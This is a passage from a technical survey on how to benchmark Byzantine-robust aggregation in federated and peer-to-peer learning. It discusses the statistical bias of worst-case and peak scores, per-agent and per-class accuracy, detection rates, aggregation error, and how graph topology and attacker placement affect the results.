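The maximum accuracy over training overstates robustness most for attacks whose errors build up slowly, such as ALIE, because the model may learn a good deal before the errors take over. It also overstates robustness for pretrained models. If the model already scores 70% when the library evaluates it before the first round, no attack can bring the result below 70%.

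Proofs of convergence don't justify using the best round either. The theorem in the truncated-quadratic paper bounds the average, over all rounds, of the squared length of the honest gradient, so the algorithm it covers outputs the model from a randomly chosen round. But an average over the whole run would be a poor benchmark score because it includes the early rounds, when even attack-free training does badly.

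### The final round or the last few

Accuracy in the final round describes the model the server would use, but it rests on one evaluation. If accuracy varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single reading is typically off by 3 points. The mean of the last ten is off by about 0.95 if the variations are independent. Neighbouring rounds usually give similar results, so spacing the evaluations out brings them closer to independence.

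The mean accuracy over the last few evaluations can be far from the accuracy of any model evaluated. If accuracy alternates between 95% and 15%, the mean is 55%. Reporting the lowest value in the same window would reveal the drops without requiring more evaluations. The mean also overstates a rule's performance when accuracy is falling steadily, since further training would make the model worse. Comparing the first and second halves of the window shows whether accuracy was still falling.

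For most benchmarks, the mean of the last few evaluations is the best basis for the other scores. The designer should set the length of this averaging window before the main runs and keep it the same for all rules. The peak is also worth recording, because a large gap between the peak and the mean shows that the model learned under the defence but later got worse. If the gap is small, the run levelled off and the choice between them hardly matters.

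### Bias in minima and maxima

Suppose six attacks are equally strong, so a rule's true accuracy is the same under each. The six measured accuracies still differ by chance. If they are independent and normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average 1.27σ too low. This bias grows with the number of attacks, from 1.03σ for four to 1.63σ for twelve. Worst-case accuracies from papers with suites of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even if the extra attacks in the larger suite are no stronger than the rest.

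Suppose two rules both have a true accuracy of 80% under all six attacks, but their measurements have standard deviations of 1 and 3 points. Their lowest measured accuracies would then average 78.7% and 76.2%, and the second rule would look worse only because its measurements are noisier.

Averaging over seeds before taking the minimum across attacks reduces the minimum's downward bias. If each run has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over ten seeds has a standard deviation of 0.95, and the minimum of six such averages is about 1.2 points too low. If the designer instead takes the minimum within each seed and then averages the minima, the bias stays at 3.8 points however many seeds there are. Averaging first also fits what an attacker can do. An attacker can find out which attack works best on average, but cannot know which one will work best with the random draws of a particular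 run.

Using the same seeds for every attack reduces the bias, because a lucky seed then raises all six accuracies together. If the accuracies under different attacks have a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls from 1.27σ to 0.40σ. The bias is close to zero if one attack is far stronger than the others, since chance then rarely changes which accuracy is lowest.

Rescoring the most damaging attack on fresh seeds, as after a screening stage, removes the remaining downward bias. The new estimate may be slightly too high, because the attack that did the most damage on the first seeds may not be the worst one on average. Reporting both estimates gives a rough range for the true worst case.

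Taking a maximum introduces the opposite error. The highest of 20 independent evaluations is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true level, which favors unstable rules. If one rule averages 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point and another averages 76% with a standard deviation of 5 points, their expected maxima are 81.9% and 85.3%. ByzFL's score combines a maximum with a minimum, so it contains both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

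Averaging over seeds can hide the fact that a rule works in some runs and collapses in others. In the MNIST tests of the truncated-quadratic paper, Krum with seven attackers averaged 66.01% accuracy under bit flipping, with a standard deviation of 48.55 points. Three runs at 94%, 94% and 10% would give almost exactly these figures, though none is near 66%. When the spread is this large, the number of collapsed runs is more informative than the mean.

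### FLPoison's averages

The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, for example, takes the mean of results across attacks. The table breaks down these means for plain averaging and four defences on MNIST, and also gives the overall means on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, uneven | FedOpt, IID | FedOpt, uneven | MNIST average | CIFAR-10 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 75.1% | 56.5% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
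| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 75.1% | 48.8% | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 72.0% | 45.8% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 85.9% | 59.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 72.0% |

Plain averaging's lead over the trimmed mean on MNIST comes entirely from uneven data. On IID data, the trimmed mean beats plain averaging by 1.4 points under FedSGD and ties with it under FedOpt. On CIFAR-10, both the trimmed mean and Krum beat plain averaging.

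The lead is also small enough that the order of plain averaging and the trimmed mean could change with other seeds. The averages per defence agree with the paper's separate averages per attack only if the run without an attack counts as a ninth attack. In that case, each MNIST average covers 36 combinations of attack, algorithm and split. If a rule collapses from 95% to 10% in one of them, its average falls by 2.4 points, so two such collapses would lower it by more than the 3.3 points between the two rules.

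Counting the attack-free run also raises all the average scores, as any weak attack would. If plain averaging scores about 95% without an attack, its mean score over the eight real attacks is roughly 58%.

These averages show that, with the chosen attacks and strengths, replacing plain averaging with Krum or the trimmed mean would not have helped on MNIST overall. They don't show that plain averaging is more robust, because a mean of 62.4% could come from 24 results near 89% and 12 near 10%, or from 36 results near 62%. An attacker could exploit the first pattern much more easily. A reader cannot work out the worst case from the averages per defence and per attack, because they do not determine the individual results.

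FLTrust has by far the highest MNIST average, at 92.0%, but its server has extra information because it trains on a small clean data set. The server compares each agent's update with its own and weights it by the cosine of the angle between them, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It rescales the updates to the length of its own before averaging them. As with Das and Sen's defence, the score therefore reflects both the method and the clean data.

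On CIFAR-10, the advantage nearly disappears, with FLTrust averaging 72.0% and DnC, which has no clean data, averaging 69.8%. Under FedOpt, DnC leads by 3.8 points on IID data and 4.6 points on uneven data. FLTrust leads overall because of its result under FedSGD on uneven data, where it scores 69.3% and DnC scores 52.3%.

### A published worst-case column

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* reports the accuracy under each of six attacks and adds a column for the lowest. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with two attackers among 25 agents, along with the means and a second minimum that excludes IPM. Correntropy aggregation uses a bell curve to give updates less weight the farther they are from the current estimate. The paper introduces the truncated-quadratic rule.

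| Rule | Mean over six attacks | Worst case | Worst case without IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-quadratic | 70.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Geometric median | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.7% | 56.0% | 66.3% |
| Correntropy aggregation | 65.6% | 41.3% | 67.4% |
| Median | 65.2% | 59.9% | 64.8% |

The pattern in the invented example also occurs in real results. Across attacks, correntropy aggregation has a slightly higher mean than median aggregation, but its worst case is 18.6 points lower.

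The new rule leads the geometric median by 2.2 points on the mean and by 8.6 on the worst case. The larger lead depends on IPM, the attack under which the other four rules in the table do worst. Without IPM, the geometric median would have had the best worst-case result, by 1.2 points. Earlier experiments had used IPM at a strength of 0.1, which plain averaging can handle. The paper instead made each malicious vector 3(n − f)/f times as long as the honest mean, or 34.5 times with two attackers among 25 agents.

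IPM should still be included, since a rule that fails under it is not robust. But this result shows how much a minimum depends on the strength of one attack. Searching over strengths, as in the suggested suite, would make the column more convincing, because the new rule might be weak at a strength the paper did not test.

The worst-case column is also wrong in 6 of the 56 rows across the paper's three tables of this kind, where the printed value is not the lowest accuracy in the row. With four attackers on CIFAR-10, for example, the column gives 61.97% for the trimmed mean, which scored 46.76% under IPM. Five of the six errors overstate the accuracy of competing rules, and the sixth overstates the new rule's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so they do not affect the paper's conclusion. Readers can correct the errors because the paper prints the accuracy under every attack.

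The paper also combines attacks by running them at the same time, either with six attackers each using a different attack or with twelve attackers, two per attack. The new rule does best in these tests as well. Mixed attacks are a reasonable model of unrelated faults, but they cannot replace the worst case, because attackers who work against each other may do less damage than the same number all using the most effective attack.

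### Numbers to report

A benchmark report should contain the following for each rule, data split and number of attackers.

| Number | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under every attack | Average the last few evaluations of each run, then average over seeds. Add an interval and the number of collapsed runs. |
| Accuracy without an attack | Do the same for the defence and for plain averaging. |
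| Worst-case accuracy | Take the lowest of the averages under attack and name the attack and its strength. Repeat that attack on fresh seeds. |
| Mean accuracy over attacks | Leave out the attack-free run and average near copies first. |
| Gap between peak and final accuracy | Subtract the average of the last few evaluations from the highest accuracy in the same run. |

A benchmark should plot the worst result across attacks against f and report the largest f at which the drop stays within a limit fixed in advance, such as 5 points below plain averaging on the honest agents. Attack impact and the area under the curve are optional, because readers can calculate both from the other figures.

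If an abstract has room for only one score, it should be the worst-case accuracy, reported with the number of attackers, the data split and the number of attacks in the suite. A mean is a reasonable headline score only for faults that no attacker chooses, and it should weight each fault by how often it occurs.

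## Measuring effects that average accuracy hides

Worst-case accuracy measures performance under the most damaging attack, but it is still an average over the whole test set. If ten hospitals each contribute the same number of test patients, a model that is right about every patient at nine of them and wrong about every patient at the other scores 90%. Accuracy also does not show whether the defence identified the attackers, or how close its aggregates came to the mean of the honest workers' updates.

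### Scores for each agent and each class

Let aᵢ be the final model's accuracy on honest agent i's test data, and r_c its accuracy on the test examples of class c, where C is the number of classes.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the worst-served honest agent | min aᵢ |
| Gap between agents | max aᵢ − min aᵢ |
| Worst-10% accuracy | mean of the lowest tenth of the aᵢ |
| Per-class accuracy | r_c for every class |
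| Mean per-class accuracy | (1/C) · Σ r_c |

Benchmarks should report the worst score alongside the gap between agents' scores, because a model that is useless to everyone also has a small gap. They must also score the same agents in runs with and without an attack. In Malkani's hospital audit, plain averaging without an attack gave the worst-served of the six centres a score of 43.8% on the skin images. When he excluded each centre in turn from the scoring, to match the runs in which that centre attacks, the minimum averaged 45.5%, although the model was the same.

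*FUSE* (2026), which presents a defence meant to serve agents more evenly, reports worst-10% accuracy under each of seven attacks. On CIFAR-10, the worst-10% accuracy of H-nobs, a competing method, was 67.3% without an attack, 46.3% under IPM and 0.35% under sign flipping. A single agent's accuracy can fall below the 10% that random guessing would score on the whole test set. For example, if a collapsed model always answers "cat", an agent without pictures of cats scores zero. The 0.35% is an average over only the three runs that reached the last round. It is safer to count unfinished runs as failures, because dropping them favours unstable methods.

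When an artificial split gives agents different mixes of labels but no other differences, per-agent accuracies add little to per-class ones. If p_ic is the share of agent i's data in class c and r_c is the model's accuracy on that class, the agent's expected accuracy is aᵢ = Σ_c p_ic · r_c. For example, an agent that has only images of the digit seven gets the model's accuracy on sevens. The designer can therefore report per-class accuracies, which are based on more test examples, and calculate the per-agent ones from them. In natural splits, data from different writers or hospitals also differ within each class, so per-agent accuracy has to be measured directly.

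Few papers report any of this. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, only two of the 50 defence papers (4%) evaluated agents separately. In their own re-test of the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, individual writers' accuracies without an attack clustered around the overall 82%, though with a wide spread. Under attack, overall accuracy was 66%, and most writers were below it. A few writers with high accuracy, or writers with many test examples, can raise the average in this way, so 66% overstates a typical writer's accuracy.

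The repair method FedRecover raised overall accuracy to 74%, and most writers were again below the average. It relies on a separate detector to remove the attackers first. When the detector missed half of the attackers and removed half of the honest agents, every writer's accuracy ended below 66%, the average before the repair.

Khan and colleagues also tested classes of unequal size by training on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, first on the balanced data and then after removing 90% of the examples of every class except class 0.

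| Training data | Score | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| Balanced | Accuracy on class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% |
| Imbalanced | Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Imbalanced | Mean per-class accuracy | 52% | 27% |
| Imbalanced | Accuracy on class 0 | 86.2% | 64.3% |

With balanced data, overall and mean per-class accuracy are equal. Under attack, the imbalanced model scores 5 points higher than the balanced one on overall accuracy but 16 points lower on mean per-class accuracy. The attack-free figures are consistent with a test set that has the same imbalance, where class 0 makes up 1,000 of 1,900 images and so dominates the overall score. On such a test set, the per-class results under attack would give an overall accuracy of about 45%, which is lower than the printed 48% but still above the balanced model's score.

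### A mild attack that harms one hospital

Malkani's version of ALIE, fixed at one standard deviation from the mean, was on average the mildest of his attacks on the heart data. With this attack, the worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 ± 0.4 points under plain averaging, 9.5 ± 0.8 under the median, and 8.6 ± 0.9 under the geometric median.

An example with a single parameter shows how this can happen. Suppose three honest hospitals propose 2, 4 and 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.94, and the attacker sends 2.06. The mean of all four values is 4.26, a quarter of a standard deviation below the honest mean. The median is the average of the middle two values, 2.06 and 4, which is 3.03, nearly three times as far from the honest mean. The median would still be 3.03 if the third hospital had proposed 90 instead of 9.

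Some of the 9.5 points may come from lost data rather than the attack itself, because a hospital that attacks also withdraws its honest data. The audit compares these two sources of loss, but not for ALIE.

On the breast cancer data, the same attack improved the overall score but harmed at least one honest region. The score is the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order of survival. It rose by 7.4 points under Krum and by 1.0 to 2.9 points under the other rules, while the worst-served honest region lost 2.9 to 8.8 points.

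The pattern is different for the skin images, where the defence harms the worst-served centre about as much as an attack would. The table averages over attackers and over all non-degenerate attacks.

| Rule | Worst-served honest centre, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 45.5% | 38.5% |
| Median | 39.0% | 39.2% |
| Centered clipping | 45.3% | 45.1% |

With the median, the worst-served centre does barely better than with plain averaging when there is an attack, and 6.5 points worse when there is none. Centered clipping avoids both losses. Judging only by the drop under attack would make the median look perfect.

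Attackers can also aim for uneven harm. *Fairis* (2026) describes fairness poisoning, in which the attacker keeps the model's accuracy within a small margin of the attack-free level and reduces only its fairness. The attacker's updates look ordinary in size and in distance from other updates, so rules like Krum and the median are unlikely to reject them. A benchmark that records only overall accuracy would count the attack as a failure.

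### Which agents a rule discounts

Robust rules can give an honest agent too little influence even when nobody attacks. Malkani measures this with relative influence, which is an agent's actual share of the aggregate divided by its nominal share. The nominal share is 1/n if the n agents are unweighted, or the agent's share of the data if they are weighted. Under plain averaging, every agent's relative influence is 1. For the median, an agent's actual share is the fraction of parameters for which its value is the median.

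The table gives the least influential institution under three unweighted rules in attack-free runs.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | Centre 0, 0.43 |
| Centered clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | Centre 0, 0.83 |

The discounted institutions have unusual updates. For the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centered clipping, the rank correlation between an institution's influence and its update's distance from the consensus ranged from −0.49 to −1.00 across the three data sets, though each correlation was computed from only four or six institutions. Small size does not explain the discounting. Switzerland has the least data of the four heart hospitals, but centre 0 has more skin images than the other five centres together,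 and West and South are the second and third largest regions.

By definition, the geometric median gives less weight to updates farther from its output y. Unless y coincides with one of the updates, it is a weighted average of them in which update xᵢ has a weight proportional to 1/‖xᵢ − y‖, so an update twice as far away counts half as much. Centered clipping also reduces the influence of distant updates, but only those beyond the radius τ.

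Robust aggregation changes which centres benefit from the model. On the skin images, the smallest centre had 1.56 to 1.67 times its nominal influence under the median and geometric median, and its own accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median. On the breast cancer data, Krum chose Canada, which had the fewest training patients (40), about 73% of the time, or 4.4 times as often as an equal share. Krum's overall score was 13 points below that of plain averaging.

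Low influence does not always mean low accuracy, though. The median halves Switzerland's influence, but the lowest accuracy at any heart hospital is 69.8% under the median, compared with 66.6% under plain averaging. In the attack-free results on the heart data, weighting by data size does more harm to the worst-served hospital.

| Rule | Average, unweighted | Worst hospital, unweighted | Average, weighted | Worst hospital, weighted |
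|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 70.9% | 66.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |
| Median | 72.8% | 69.8% | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 65.8% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
| Centered clipping | 73.4% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 61.6% |

Weighting the hospitals raises average accuracy in every case, but it also lowers the minimum. The average rises partly because it counts each hospital by its number of test patients, which is nearly proportional to the weights. The weighted median gives Switzerland a relative influence of 0.00, yet its average accuracy is still higher than that of the unweighted median.

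### How small test sets limit these scores

Switzerland has 16 test patients, so each patient accounts for 6.25 points of accuracy. Taking the minimum over agents makes the problem worse, for the same reason as taking it over attacks. Suppose 100 agents have 50 test examples each and the model's true accuracy is 80% for every agent. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 65%, and the worst-10% accuracy about 70%. More training seeds do not help, because every seed uses the same test examples.

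On the skin images, Malkani scores each centre only on classes with at least five test images there. Raising this minimum to ten removes the smallest centre altogether but changes the worst-centre scores with one attacker by at most 1.5 points. For breast cancer survival, he requires at least three test deaths in a region, which excludes Europe and Canada.

Even three deaths are very few. The South region has four, in 44 comparable pairs, so each death accounts for an average of 11 pairs, or 25 points of the region's C-index. With median aggregation, South's C-index fell by 14 to 17 points whenever any one of four other regions carried out the mild ALIE attack. That drop is only six or seven pairs, so Malkani is right not to call it a finding.

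A designer can reduce the bias by identifying the worst-served agent on validation data and reporting that agent's accuracy on separate test data. Resampling each agent's test examples with replacement and recalculating the scores gives a rough interval. If the interval is wider than the differences between rules, the benchmark should report the agents' scores without using them to rank the rules.

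### Whether a defence finds the attackers

Some defences decide which agents to exclude, so a benchmark can score those decisions directly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest agents that the defence excludes, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of Byzantine agents that it keeps. The Byzantine share of the remaining group is

f · FNR / (f · FNR + (n − f)(1 − FPR)).

This is below the original f/n only if FPR and FNR add up to less than 1. The table applies the formula to FLDetector under the attack that Khan and colleagues tailored to it.

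| Data and algorithm | FPR | FNR | Byzantine share before | Byzantine share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, FedSGD or FedAvg | 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| MNIST, FedSGD | 45% | 100% | 20% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 17% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 37% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed every attacker, even without the tailored attack. Khan and colleagues explain that different writers' updates lie far apart, so a malicious update can blend in. The detector's false positive rate was zero, but so is that of any detector that flags no agents. Such a detector also classifies 80% of agents correctly when 20% are Byzantine, so the share of correct decisions is a poor metric. On MNIST, FLDetector made matters worse by removing only honest agents.

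Good detection can go with poor accuracy. Despite the good detection in the last row, about 33 of the 43 excluded agents were honest. Excluding them removes their data from training, and if they held most of the data for some class, the model may never learn that class.

The backdoor tests in *LiBRA* show this. Each round included ten agents, two of them Byzantine. Under the one-pixel trigger, neither Krum nor Multi-Krum admitted an attacker in any of 90 late rounds, pooled over three combinations of data and model. The table gives the results for the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Krum-Lite, one of the paper's own rules, works like Krum but compares the models' responses to artificial inputs instead of their parameters.

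| Rule | Honest updates used per round | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 8 of 8 | 82.0% | 98.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 3 of 8 | 77.4% | 10.4% |
| Krum | 1 of 8 | 71.4% | 10.6% |
| Krum-Lite | 1 of 8 | 76.9% | 9.9% |

Krum admits no attackers, but it discards seven of eight honest updates and loses 10.6 points of accuracy. Krum-Lite also admits no attackers and uses only one update, yet it scores 5.4 points higher, so the choice of honest agent matters too. All of these runs used IID data. Discarding honest agents would probably reduce accuracy more with uneven data.

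Pooled counts can also mislead. Under this trigger, Bulyan admitted an attacker in 24 of 90 rounds across three combinations. Most of those 24 rounds probably came from one combination, because the backdoor succeeded on 52.8% of triggered inputs there and on about 10% in the other two. If all 24 did, Bulyan admitted an attacker in 24 of that combination's 30 rounds.

*LiBRA* also reports the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest agent. The AUC covers the whole ranking, but a rule that picks one update needs only the least suspicious agent to be honest. In one test under the nine-pixel trigger, a score with an AUC of 0.702 on Fashion-MNIST never ranked an attacker as least suspicious, while another with an AUC of 0.703 on CIFAR-10 did in 6% of rounds.

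Poor detection can also be harmless. An attacker that sends the honest mean, as ALIE does at strength zero, is undetectable but does no damage. In other cases, removing most of the attackers barely improves the model. When Khan and colleagues gave FedRecover a detector with a 30% FPR and a 30% FNR on FEMNIST, the Byzantine share fell from 20% to about 10%, but the repaired model reached only 67% accuracy, one point above the damaged one.

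### Aggregation error

Rules such as the trimmed mean do not classify agents, so detection rates do not apply to them. A benchmark can instead measure aggregation error, the distance between a rule's output R and the mean x̄ of the honest updates. Dividing its square by the honest variance, which is the average squared distance of the honest updates from x̄, gives

‖R − x̄‖² / ((1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²), with the sum over i in H.

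Under the definition by Allouah and colleagues, an (f, κ)-robust rule must keep this ratio at or below κ for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones.

In the first section's worked example, the honest updates are (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and the attacker sends (−4, −5, −6). The trimmed mean has a squared error of 6.75 and a ratio of 6.75/18 = 0.375. Plain averaging has a squared error of 4 + 6.25 + 9 = 19.25 and a ratio of 19.25/18 ≈ 1.07.

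Each ratio is only a lower bound on the rule's κ, because it comes from a single attack. If the attacker multiplies its vector by ten, the ratio for plain averaging rises to 32, and no finite κ covers every attack on plain averaging. Krum's ratio is 0 against the original attacker and 1.5 against one that sends (0, 1, 2).

For the trimmed mean with four agents and one attacker, a short calculation gives κ exactly. Allouah and colleagues prove that a bound for single numbers carries over to vectors if the rule treats each parameter separately. Shift and rescale the three honest numbers so that they become 0, t and 1. The rule averages the middle two of the four values, so the attacker does the most harm from one end of the range. If it sends 0 or less, the output is t/2 and the ratio is

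(2 − t)² / (8(t² − t + 1)).

This equals 0.5 at t = 0 and is smaller for every other t up to 1. By symmetry, the same holds for an attacker at the other end. The trimmed mean's κ is therefore 0.5, the lowest possible for any rule in a group of this size. The general formula that Allouah and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean gives 4.5, which is nine times as large. In the example, t is 0.5 in every coordinate, which gives the 0.375 measured above.

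Recording the ratio in every round takes no extra training. The library of González and colleagues already searches for the attack strength that moves the output farthest from the honest mean. Since the attacker cannot change the honest variance, that strength also gives the highest ratio. The designer can also change which vectors count as honest, because the definition covers every choice of honest set. In the example, treating (7, 8, 9) as the false update raises the trimmed mean's ratio to 0.46, a better lower bound from the same four vectors.

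The coefficient κ also limits the damage to training. Suppose the honest loss is smooth with constant L, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and the honest variance never exceeds G². Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds of full gradients at learning rate 1/L, the model with the smallest aggregate satisfies

‖∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(L_H(θ₀) − L*)/T,

where θ₀ is the starting model and L* the lowest possible honest loss. The second term shrinks as training goes on and the first does not. For a single finished run, the largest ratio over all rounds can take the place of κ, since the bound needs to hold only for the updates that occurred. It says nothing about runs under other attacks.

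The ratio can be low even when the output ignores an agent's proposal. In the earlier example with proposals of 2, 4 and 9, the median has a ratio of 0.45. This is within its κ of 0.5, which it shares with the trimmed mean because the two coincide for four agents. Yet the output averages only 2.06 and 4 and leaves out the hospital that proposed 9. The ratio can also be huge when the error is harmless, because the honest variance is close to zero if honest updates nearly agree, as with IID data and large batches. A benchmark should therefore record the squared error and the honest variance separately.

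## Benchmarks for networks without a central server

In peer-to-peer learning, no server combines the updates. Each agent keeps its own model, trains it on its own data and exchanges it with its neighbours, the agents it has links to. In the simplest version, gossip averaging, agent i then replaces its model xᵢ with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models:

xᵢ ← Σ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Agent i commonly gives neighbour j's model the weight Wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of agent i, and gives the remaining weight to its own model. If the links connect all the agents and no agent trains or attacks, repeated averaging brings every agent's model to the mean of the starting models.

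A benchmark for a network without a central server must score many models instead of one. An attacker can send different vectors to different neighbours in the same round, which a single server would prevent. The attacker also reaches distant agents only through other agents, so its position in the network can matter as much as the number of attackers.

### One attacker in two positions

Suppose agents A1, A2 and A3 are all linked to one another, and so are B1, B2 and B3. A seventh agent, M, is linked to A3 and B1 and is the only connection between the groups. Each agent in group A holds the number 0, each agent in group B holds 10, and M holds 5. The task is to compute the mean of the honest agents' numbers. One agent is Byzantine and stops sending, so each of its neighbours adds the weight it gave that agent to the weight it gives its own number.

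If the silent agent is A1, the other six are still connected. Gossip averaging brings them all to their mean, 5.83, so the fault is harmless. If the silent agent is M, the honest mean is 5, but group A stays at 0 and group B at 10. No aggregation rule can fix this, because honest agents in one group receive no messages from honest agents in the other.

M can also cause the split without going silent, by sending 0 to A3 and 10 to B1. Every honest agent then receives only values equal to its own, so a robust rule has nothing to reject.

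A robust rule can split the network even when all seven agents are honest. A3 has the values 0, 0, 0 and 5, so the median and the trimmed mean with f = 1 both return 0. B1 gets 10 in the same way, and M stays at 5. No agent changes its value, although plain averaging would have brought every agent to 5.

### Scoring many models

Let h be the number of honest agents and x̄ the average of their final models. A benchmark should report at least these scores, with every model evaluated on the same test set:

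| Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Average the accuracies of the h honest models |
| Worst accuracy | Take the lowest of those accuracies |
| Disagreement | (1/h) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², over the honest agents |

The worst accuracy differs from the per-agent score in the previous section, where all agents shared one model and only their test data varied.

In mean estimation, where the goal is the honest mean ā, disagreement is one part of the total error:

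(1/h) Σ ‖xᵢ − ā‖² = ‖x̄ − ā‖² + (1/h) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖².

The left side is the average squared error of the agents' models. The first term on the right is the squared error of the averaged model, and the second is disagreement. The table applies this to the seven-agent network with M as the attacker, so ā is 5.

| Final values of the six honest agents | Squared error of the averaged model | Disagreement | Average squared error |
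|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the averaged model is perfect, but no agent has that model. In the second row, the agents all agree on the same wrong answer. The average error is the same in both rows, so it can't be used to tell whether the agents disagree or have all been misled.

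A benchmark that reports only accuracy within clusters can also miss a split between them. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, trained on CIFAR-10 with IID data and no attackers, in a network of two fully connected clusters joined by one link. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the average of the models within each cluster scored over 80% accuracy, but the average of all the agents' models scored below 30%. The clusters had learned two different models that did not combine well.

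The comparison runs should include agents that train alone. If these agents do as well as the defended network, the defence may merely be discarding what neighbours send.

The number of averaging steps between gradient steps also affects these scores. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) proves that, within the limits of its theory, repeated robust averaging brings disagreement to zero while the attackers' bias on the mean can build up. A defence could therefore look better on disagreement just because it averages more often.

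### Choosing the graph

| Graph | What it is useful for | Effect of the attackers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with every pair linked | Comparison with results from a server | None, because all positions are equivalent |
| Ring | Slow spread of information over few links | Two attackers that are not neighbours cut it |
| Random, with each pair linked with probability p | Varying connectivity through p | Depends on the draw |
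| Two clusters joined by few links | Testing whether information crosses | Largest at the joining links |

Whether a benchmark adds attackers or converts honest agents also affects the graph. Attaching attackers to a fixed honest graph keeps the honest agents connected in every run, so the benchmark never tests what happens when attackers cut the network. Converting honest agents can disconnect the remaining ones, and the designer has to check for this because a low score is not evidence against the defence if the honest agents were disconnected.

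He et al. measure the weight of the attackers among each honest agent's neighbours, because the total number of attackers is not very informative in a sparse graph. With the weights given earlier, an attacker that lies about its number of neighbours still cannot raise its weight at agent i above 1/(dᵢ + 1).

Gaucher and colleagues relate the attackers in each neighbourhood to the algebraic connectivity of the honest agents' graph, μ₂. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has each agent's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link. It is zero if the graph is disconnected and h if it is complete. If an honest agent can have up to b Byzantine neighbours and all links have equal weight, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every graph with a given μ₂ unless

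2b < μ₂.

In a complete graph, this becomes h > 2f, so fewer than a third of the agents can be Byzantine. With 26 agents, the limit is 8 attackers, compared with 12 with a trusted server.

One of their test graphs has 26 honest agents in two fully connected clusters of 13. Each agent is also linked to eight agents in the other cluster, which gives the graph an algebraic connectivity (μ₂) of 16. With eight attackers in each honest agent's neighbourhood, the guarantee no longer holds, even though 20 of the agent's 28 neighbours are honest. The attackers can pose as a third cluster, and an honest agent then cannot tell which of the two outside groups is real.

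In the seven-agent network with A1 as the attacker, μ₂ is about 0.32, so even one active attacker exceeds the limit. The limit applies to a class of graphs, and an algorithm may still work on a particular graph beyond it.

### Data that differ between clusters

The link between two clusters matters most when each cluster has data the other lacks. To test this on MNIST, He and colleagues used two clusters of ten honest agents, with no attackers. One cluster held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9.

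The geometric median, the trimmed mean and the MOZI filter all stopped at 50% accuracy, which is what a model scores if it recognizes only five of the ten digits. The agent at the link receives one model from the other cluster and nine from its own, so these rules discard the outside model as an outlier. Adding a second link between the clusters did not improve their accuracy. Bucketing improved the trimmed mean's accuracy but raised the geometric median's by only 1%. All the rules exceeded 50% when He and colleagues combined bucketing with the second link.

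Their own method, ClippedGossip, matched plain averaging. It is a form of centered clipping in which each agent uses its own model as the reference point, so an unusual model still has some effect. In the seven-agent example with a radius of τ = 1, A3 would move a quarter of a unit towards M in the first round instead of staying at 0.

With IID data, the same graph would have been a much easier test, because each cluster could have learned all ten digits from its own data. A benchmark should therefore test the same graph both with the classes split between clusters and with the data shuffled across them.

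### Measuring the effect of placement

Most papers choose the attackers' positions without examining the effect. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) found no common convention in seven earlier papers. Those papers' methods included placing attackers at random, placing them ad hoc, and making the last agents in the list the attackers. Random placement is still used, for example in *FedSharp* (2026), which arranges its agents in a ring.

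Gabrielli and Tolomei score a placement by the honest agents' exposure to the attackers over T rounds:

Φ = (1/h) · Σ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ, summed over rounds t = 1 to T, honest agents i and attackers k.

Here (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ is the weight of agent k's starting model in agent i's model after t rounds of averaging. The search requires no training runs. It adds attackers one at a time, each time picking the one that raises Φ most, then swaps agents in and out until no swap raises Φ further.

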